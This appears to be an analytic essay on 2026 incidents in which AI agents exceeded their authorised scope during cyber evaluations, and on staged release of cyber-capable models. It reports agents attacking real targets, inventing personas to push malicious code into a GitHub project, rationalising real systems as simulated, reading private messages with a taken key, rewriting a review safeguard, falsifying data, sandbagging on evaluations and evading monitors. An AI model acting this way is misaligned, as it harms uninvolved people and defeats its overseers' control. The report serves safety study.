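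The results for the internal model undermine the encouraging part of the July report. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further block of ten actions, it would have a 50% chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the model's actual behaviour.

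Anthropic also withdrew its July claim that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, since it had relied too much on what the models wrote. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. The internal model had clearly identified 31% of the evidence it gathered while testing its connection as real, and fresh copies did so for 66%.

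The models could therefore read the evidence correctly, but did so less often during an attack. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. Researchers once asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing anyway, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%. Even if 5% was accurate, it was a poor reason to continue, since five in every 100 such attacks would hit a real target.

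In July Anthropic suggested that the models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had listed the permitted systems. Its later tests make this less certain. A reminder of the limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A rule given at the start might work better, because the model would not yet have committed to an attack. But these runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so the rule would soon be thousands of turns old.

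Most of these figures come from Anthropic's investigation of its own models, and language models did much of the grading. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

### AISI's test with the internet open

AISI gave the agents in its test internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that developers run around a model to block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July.

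In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site for sharing and developing software. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. The agent invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code.

The agent had chosen its targets because of coincidental matches. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that one project's name matched a word from the range's fictional setting, and that another developer's email domain matched an entry in the agent's own network records. Neither developer was connected to AISI. Opus 4.7 had found its victim in a similar way, through a company name. A made-up name that matches a real one is harmless on a closed network, but an agent with internet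 access can look it up.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, noticed the malicious code and warned the maintainer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, he did not know he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt himself when two accounts disagreed with him. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on someone being alert.

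AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and the team ended every run within an hour. Nobody had been monitoring the evaluation itself for such behaviour.

### Rates by model

Mythos 5 was tested in 43 of the 122 runs and acted outside the limits of the test in nine of them (21%). The 95% interval, calculated as for The Last Ones, is 10% to 36%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs (3%), with an interval of just under 0.1% to 15%.

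The intervals overlap, but if the ten affected runs had fallen at random among the two models' 78 runs, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. This calculation treats the runs as independent, which they were not, because one agent left public messages for others attempting the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The Hacker News also points out that AISI has not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

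The other five models took no unsanctioned action in a combined 44 runs. If the runs were split equally, each model had about nine, and a model that took no unsanctioned action in nine runs could still have a true rate of up to 28%. These results are therefore weak evidence that any one of the five was safer than Mythos 5.

AISI's ten runs in 122 and Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 differ by a factor of thousands as rates, but they are not comparable because the two organisations counted different things. AISI counted runs with any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts, while Anthropic counted incidents in which a model broke into an organisation. The attack on the GitHub project failed, so Anthropic's definition would exclude it.

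The denominators differ even more. Every agent in AISI's test had internet access and a very hard task. Anthropic counted all runs in which a model might have reached the internet, presumably including many in which it had no reason to try. Anthropic's own figures show how arbitrary such a denominator is. In July, three incidents in 141,006 runs gave a rate of one in 47,000. In September, after a wider search, four incidents in 481 million records gave a rate of one in 120 million. The rate fell about 2,500-fold because the denominator changed, not because the models became safer.

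A useful comparison would count only runs in which the agent had open internet access and had run out of obvious ways to reach its goal. Neither organisation has published that count.

### What AISI's agent believed

AISI's August report describes the evidence on the agent's beliefs as mixed. According to Obsolete, the agent at first ruled out one method because it would cause real-world harm. It then wavered on whether it was in a simulation. It finally concluded that it was on the real GitHub and that "the consequences are genuine", but continued the attack. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent accepted that GitHub was real but thought the developers were part of the test.

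An agent that thinks the whole internet is simulated might stop if it learned that the internet is real. An agent that knows this but thinks its victim has agreed to take part, as Opus 4.7 did, would need to learn that the victim has not agreed. An agent that knows both facts and still attacks has not made a factual mistake.

AISI examined these possibilities in an analysis published on 23 October. Its researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of the events so far and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm. They then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the edit did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model sometimes answered that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out.

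Mythos 5 often mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never mistook a simulated target for a real one. A model that was merely confused would probably have made both kinds of mistake. AISI calls this one-sided pattern motivated reasoning, because the conclusions consistently allowed the task to continue.

Anthropic had found that a plain statement did stop Mythos 5 in the PyPI incident. Both results may be right, because Anthropic put its statement in the last thing the model read, while AISI put its own in a summary of earlier events. Anthropic also measured a loss of effect over three turns, which is consistent with this explanation. But the incidents also differed in other ways, and nobody has published a test that changes only the position of the statement.

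The behaviour was unusually strong in Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed AISI's incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. But AISI also found similar behaviour in other models, including GPT-6 Astra. It cautions that its analysis covers only cybersecurity tests, and that a model's written reasoning alone cannot show what caused its actions.

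### Evaluation awareness in both directions

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Researchers first worried that a model would behave well when it suspected a test and worse in real use. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. In its experiments, models acting as company assistants had an opportunity to blackmail an executive. Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test.

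Models are also fairly good at recognising tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) gave models records from tests and from real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In April 2026 an agent in one of AISI's isolated environments identified the institute by name, despite efforts to prevent this.

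A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Failure First, a website that analysed Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives a figure of about 29% for this unstated awareness. If that second-hand figure is roughly right, a tester who searches only the written reasoning will miss many cases.

The incidents of 2026 showed the opposite danger, that a model may mistake real systems for a test and behave worse. Anthropic built a simulated challenge that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, and counted the runs in which a model took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of its environment was fake. The models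 were right, since the whole environment was simulated, and Anthropic is unsure what they would have done on the live internet.

A simple formula shows why the direction matters. Let w be the share of runs in which a model thinks it is in a test, a the rate of harmful behaviour when it thinks so, and b the rate when it thinks the situation is real. The overall rate is then

w × a + (1 − w) × b.

Suppose a model thinks it is in a test in 80% of evaluation runs and 10% of runs in real use. In the blackmail figures, the rate of harmful behaviour is 6.5% when the model thinks it is in a test and 55.1% when it thinks the situation is real. At those rates, harmful behaviour would appear in about 16% of evaluation runs and about 50% of runs in real use. If a model instead misbehaved in 40% of the runs it thought were tests and in no others, the rates would be 32% in evaluation and 4% in real use.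 A tester who knows only the evaluation result therefore cannot tell whether the rate in real use is higher or lower.

The formula assumes that the belief comes first and influences the behaviour. If a model decides to continue and then writes, as an excuse, that its target is simulated, making it better at recognising reality may not help. The findings on biased reasoning suggest that models make such excuses at least sometimes, though Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

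Models have some reason to expect a simulation, because much of their training takes place in simulated environments. Anthropic suggests that this may bias them towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 environments a model encounters are simulated, and that it finds evidence 100 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. The probability that it is on the real internet rises from 0.1% to only about 9%.

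More realistic test environments weaken this evidence, making it harder for an agent to notice that it has left the test. If a cyber range reproduced real websites and certificates perfectly, an agent would be equally likely to see them there and on the live internet, so they would not help it tell the two apart. But the likelihood of a simulation does not by itself make an attack acceptable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had used that likelihood as an excuse in only about 0.025% of its training episodes, for example to pay with a colleague's credit card. It was right that those episodes were simulated, and Anthropic could not identify a single cause of its later behaviour.

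### Realism at outsiders' risk

*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which AISI published in August 2025, a year before its own incident, observed that models become harder to test safely as they become more capable. Evaluators who block internet access may underestimate an agent that depends on downloaded tools and documentation, but allowing access puts people at risk who have no part in the test and cannot stop it.

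AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and said it did not review that judgment quickly enough. In August it promised detailed controls on which parts of the internet an agent could reach, real-time monitoring that could block actions, and checks that every task had a permitted solution. The checks addressed a fault in the July test, where some agents' instructions wrongly suggested that no such solution existed. But other agents went outside the limits even though they had everything they needed to complete the task.

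A list of permitted sites offers limited protection, because agents can publish code on GitHub and PyPI as well as download tools from them. An evaluator could instead supply read-only local copies. These would preserve much of the benefit of internet access, although agents could not download anything the evaluator had not included.

On 1 October AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remained. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the institute decided to run future evaluations without internet access. AISI's Zero Energy range had no internet access.

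Monitoring could make a more open test safer, but a model's false reasoning can mislead the monitor. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews records after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. It flagged about 50% when that reasoning was removed. Anthropic has since added monitors that stop a run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents.

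The companies also became more cautious about outside testing. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company later withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release tests.

### The supply-chain attack in simulation

AISI next simulated the entire supply-chain scenario, including the people and projects an agent might attack, so no outsider could be harmed. It published the results on 28 September. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), from the news site The Next Web, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Nobody had asked either model to attack those targets, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

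OpenAI, by contrast, reported that in its own tests GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be correct, because a model can follow more rules on average and still behave worse in one kind of situation. GPT-6 Astra is also better at attacking systems, and AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so some of the difference may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness.

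Neither percentage is a forecast for the live internet. The 29.2% figure is too high if GPT-6 Astra attacked mainly in runs where it had recognised the simulation, and too low if it held back in some of those runs because it suspected that AISI was testing its behaviour. In a September update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a related warning about the company's own results. It says that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

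The simulation is more useful for comparing models, since both faced the same scenario, and for finding problems that broader tests miss. Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In the simulated challenge, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 39%. Anthropic had never before tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It built this one after the incidents showed the need for it, just as CrowdStrike added checks on the 21st field after its own failure.

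## Cyber-capable models released in stages

The developers whose models attacked outsiders during tests also had to decide who could use those models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released their most capable models in stages, much as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare now release updates. An AI model can do harm by accident, as a faulty update can, but people may also use it to do harm on purpose.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

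In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview first to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The model could help them find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a model as capable. That month it took over AISI's weakly defended simulated network in three of ten attempts. This result supported caution, but it did not show how well the model would perform against a company with a security team.

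OpenAI responded a week later with its own model for security work. It refused fewer legitimate security tasks and could help analyse programs without their source code. According to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic's Mythos for cybersecurity*, OpenAI presented this as broader access for verified defenders, in contrast to a tool for a small group of major companies. Both companies wanted to check who their users were, but they disagreed about how many to admit.

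In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 together with Fable 5, which it made more widely available. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* noted that by September Anthropic and Google were both keeping the most cyber-capable configurations of their current models behind separate access tiers. This let customers use a model for ordinary work without getting its full cyber capabilities.

Careful choice of customers could not prevent every surprise. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during evaluations, where no customer was involved.

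OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that in June the company first released the models to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI planned to make the models generally available within weeks. But restricting access did not satisfy everyone. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported on 3 September that the Pentagon had just affirmed its ban on Mythos.

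### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of dangerous capability and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack "against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

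On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinion. The announcement gave no scores. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

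Deciding that a capability cannot be ruled out takes much less evidence than demonstrating it. The lower standard is sensible when wrongly assuming a capability causes a delay of a few weeks, while missing one might release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. It also suits cyber tests, because a model may fail only because it ran out of time or money.

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to assign the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. On this test Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

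Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

These tests partly close the gap between a laboratory and the "real-world" systems in the first condition, because the software under attack was real. A browser flaw is the same on a tester's computer and a stranger's if both run the same version with the same settings. Attacks on whole networks depend on much more, such as how staff have assigned permissions and whether anyone reads the alerts.

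These results are weaker evidence that the model meets the exact wording of the condition. One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, and the announcement mentions no attack on anything like the controls of a power station. It also doesn't explain how much the experts helped, and the condition requires a model to work without people. OpenAI's summary is milder than its definition. It describes a model that can attack many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", and leaves out the word "critical".

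Evidence for the second condition was thinner at the time. Irregular had tested Astra on ten scenarios that each required a whole attack, including planning and recovery from mistakes. Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten at least once. But Irregular had designed the scenarios itself, and it reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's Zero Energy result fits the second condition better, but it came three months later and was also obtained on a simulated network.

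A model needs to meet only one of the conditions to receive the designation, so weak evidence for the second does not make the designation wrong. OpenAI seems to have had good evidence about a few real products and judged that the ability would extend to others. That is a reasonable basis for requiring more safeguards, but a poor one for estimating how many power stations or banks the model could break into.

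### A release limited by function

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted cyber defenders, got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

A few days leave little time to learn from the first group. OpenAI's restrictions on what the model would do were more lasting. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, users could ask for defensive help such as a security review of their code, but OpenAI blocked requests to create exploits. It planned to offer advanced security work first to a small group of testers and then to a larger group of defenders, under an arrangement called Daybreak Blue.

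This kind of staging works only if the restrictions hold when many people try to get round them. OpenAI tested Astra on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help that it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the cyber set, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep trying, so for some tests OpenAI used a stricter measure, which counts a model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a series. If each new prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one of ten prompts would work about 59% of the time. The real risk per prompt is probably lower, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts and runs classifiers around the released model.

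Astra might also exceed its instructions without a malicious user. Most of OpenAI's own results on this risk were encouraging. When models met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol attacked planted targets outside its task in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Six days after release, OpenAI added that this test had covered only two planted services and was limited evidence about other tasks.

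Before the release, AISI had found a less reassuring result in its simulation of the supply-chain attack. When the instructions did not specify whether internet access was allowed, Astra went outside the scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI added a sentence explicitly ruling out internet access, Astra did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). The model's safety therefore depends partly on how carefully a customer writes instructions.

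Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had access to a nearly final version of Astra for three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, at its higher reasoning settings, Astra wrote in 41% to 51% of samples that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and the short time available.

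OpenAI released Astra with an additional safeguard, a set of classifiers that examine the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. If they detect possible unauthorised behaviour, they can stop the task. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the developer interface stops. OpenAI warned that the classifiers would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

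The monitoring can warn OpenAI of problems, like the crash reports that CrowdStrike needed from its first group of machines. But it is less effective for Astra, because Astra's written reasoning revealed less of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

### Forecasts and actual use

A developer's own staff usually use a model before outsiders receive it. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that this internal use had revealed problems that its tests had not. After several incidents, it had paused internal deployment of a model built for long tasks, then resumed it with monitoring. Long tasks are likely to produce surprises because an agent working for many hours meets more obstacles than one in a short test and has more chances to look for a way around them.

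OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests, which measure whether a model respects its limits, before anyone could use it internally. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before letting more staff use it as a coding agent. During this internal stage, OpenAI noticed that agents working for the same user sometimes communicated with one another. The alignment tests did not cover this behaviour, nor did any of OpenAI's published measurements of contact between agents.

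OpenAI also tried to forecast how Astra would behave as a coding agent. It took 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, and removed the last turn of each conversation. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new one, while another language model imitated the tools they called. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

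If Sol and Astra had the same true rate, chance would very rarely produce a split as uneven as 34 to 73. Even so, Astra's rate of 0.063% would mean about 630 flagged actions in every million tasks. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live.

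The forecast has several weaknesses. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less about it. If the monitor detected Astra's serious misbehaviour less than about 47% as often as Sol's, Astra would be no safer than Sol. The models also wrote only one turn each, so the simulation could not show problems that build up over a long task. OpenAI's staff use Codex differently from its customers, so the company called the results more useful for assessing internal risk than for directly measuring risk to outsiders.

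OpenAI checked how realistic the simulation was by showing another model the original and simulated versions of the same turn and asking which was real. The judge chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The models reasoned about how they would be graded or monitored almost equally often in the simulation and in actual use.

This last result compares a simulation with real use, but it covers only what the models wrote about oversight and does not measure how often they did harm. OpenAI published the forecast on the day of release, before it could compare the forecast with real use, and none of the updates it listed up to 29 September added that comparison. Such a comparison could show OpenAI how far to trust its next forecast, which would deserve less trust if customers' tasks had produced ten times the forecast rate.

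### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version of Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Hale (2026) covered the withdrawal the next day in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. OpenAI did sell the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol.

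In this case the tests revealed a problem and the company acted on it before customers were exposed, whereas in other cases a clean test gave false reassurance. It also shows why a successful release is weak evidence about the next version. GPT-6 Astra had done well on OpenAI's tests of authorised scope only weeks earlier, and its successor apparently did not. Without published scores, though, nobody outside the company can tell how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was, or whether OpenAI applied a stricter standard after the summer's incidents.

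On 5 November OpenAI introduced a separate security model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Defenders could apply for access through Daybreak. Twelve days later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that both became available at the same time in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the developer interface, with no group of organisations getting them first.

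OpenAI again restricted functions instead. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both reached the Critical level. On a test using flaws in V8 and Chrome disclosed between June and August, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 50.5% for GPT-6.2 Sol, at a quarter of the price, and 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore made its default refusals stricter, and acknowledged that this left the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for security work that it permits. Only a smaller group of defenders, approved for the Daybreak Red tier, could get GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals.

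PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* criticised the release as incautious. OpenAI had just limited its most capable security model to vetted teams, and now it was selling models of comparable ability to anyone, including people probing a bank's customer portal. The article doesn't mention the stricter refusals, which are OpenAI's answer to this criticism. That answer depends on how well the refusals work, and in early tests the new models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI adjusted them before release, but in his review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considered this only a partial remedy.

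Mowshowitz was also unimpressed that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests. He argued that an equal score now meant less, because the new model showed more signs of recognising evaluations and was better at evading monitors in some tests. He also suspected that it had underperformed on some biological tests because it sensed that it was being evaluated, though he left open whether this was a conscious choice. This suspicion is his interpretation of mixed results and nobody has confirmed it, but his argument about equal scores doesn't depend on it.

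### How staging a model differs from staging an update

CrowdStrike wants the first machines that receive a file to resemble the rest, whereas a developer that releases a model to vetted defenders chooses them because they differ from other users. The developer can learn from these defenders whether the model is useful, how often it interrupts legitimate work and whether it exceeds its instructions, but almost nothing about what criminals will do with it.

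Even a random first group would need to be very large to be likely to include an attacker. Suppose one user in 100,000 would seriously try to attack someone with the model. A random group of 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of including such a person, and vetting lowers that chance further. If 50 million people later get access, about 500 of them will try. The developer should therefore expect no misuse in the first stage, whether or not the safeguards work.

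Unlike software faults, attackers look for ways to get past a test, and they share what they find. If one in 10,000 people who try can find a jailbreak that works for everyone, a group of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of finding one, and a group of 100,000 almost certainly would. Developers can hire testers to look for jailbreaks before release, as OpenAI does, and can give them more permissive access than the public gets. But developers still have to guess how inventive a much larger number of strangers will be.

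Misuse also takes longer to detect than a crash. A crashed computer stops reporting within minutes, but an intruder who used a model to write an exploit has reason to stay hidden, and the victim may never learn how the exploit was made. The developer can search its records for suspicious requests, but an attacker may split the work into innocent-looking requests across several conversations. OpenAI extended its monitoring across conversations for high-risk users partly to catch this.

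A model on the developer's servers is easier to withdraw than CrowdStrike's file was, because the company can switch off everyone's access at once without anyone visiting 8.5 million machines. But it cannot take back an exploit that the model has already written, or the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once someone has copied them. A thief can run the copy without classifiers or monitoring and train away its refusals. OpenAI encrypts its stored copies of Astra for this reason. A developer that publishes the weights gives up control of the model at any later stage.

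Competitors can also copy part of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation for GPT-6.2. Each additional customer could be used to copy the model this way, so wider access increases the risk even if every customer's requests look harmless.

### The case for and against a small first group

The main argument for limited access is that defenders can use the model to remove some of the flaws that later users might exploit. If a browser maker finds a flaw during the restricted stage, it can send the repair to everyone who uses the browser, including people outside the programme. Ordinary software updates have no equivalent benefit, because an update released to 1% of machines leaves the rest unchanged. Developers can also use the restricted stage to improve their safeguards.

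Critics object that limited access delays defenders outside the group. A hospital with its own old booking system gains nothing when a large software company checks a browser, and nobody in Project Glasswing was likely to check the hospital's system. Volunteers who maintain widely used software may have the same problem unless the model's developer gives them access. Broad refusals cause a similar delay even after general release, because a small company's administrator may need the help that the model refuses to give. OpenAI made part of this argument against Anthropic in April, and by September it was limiting Astra's advanced functions to a small group of testers.

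The benefit of restricting a model depends largely on whether attackers have to wait too. A few months of restriction does the hospital little harm and gives software companies a head start if attackers have no comparable model. But if attackers can use a jailbreak, a stolen copy or another developer's model, the restriction mainly keeps the tool from honest people. If Haigh is right that comparable open-weight models will appear during 2027, any head start from restricting GPT-6.2 Astra will probably last no more than about a year.

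The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of research on advanced AI, concludes that tests before release predict real-world risk only weakly. This supports releasing a model gradually, since later stages may reveal what the tests missed, but it also makes it harder to decide when a stage should end. If OpenAI doesn't know how much a clean test result lowers the risk of misuse, neither a test score nor a first month without reported misuse by vetted users clearly shows when to open Daybreak Red to the hospital's administrator.
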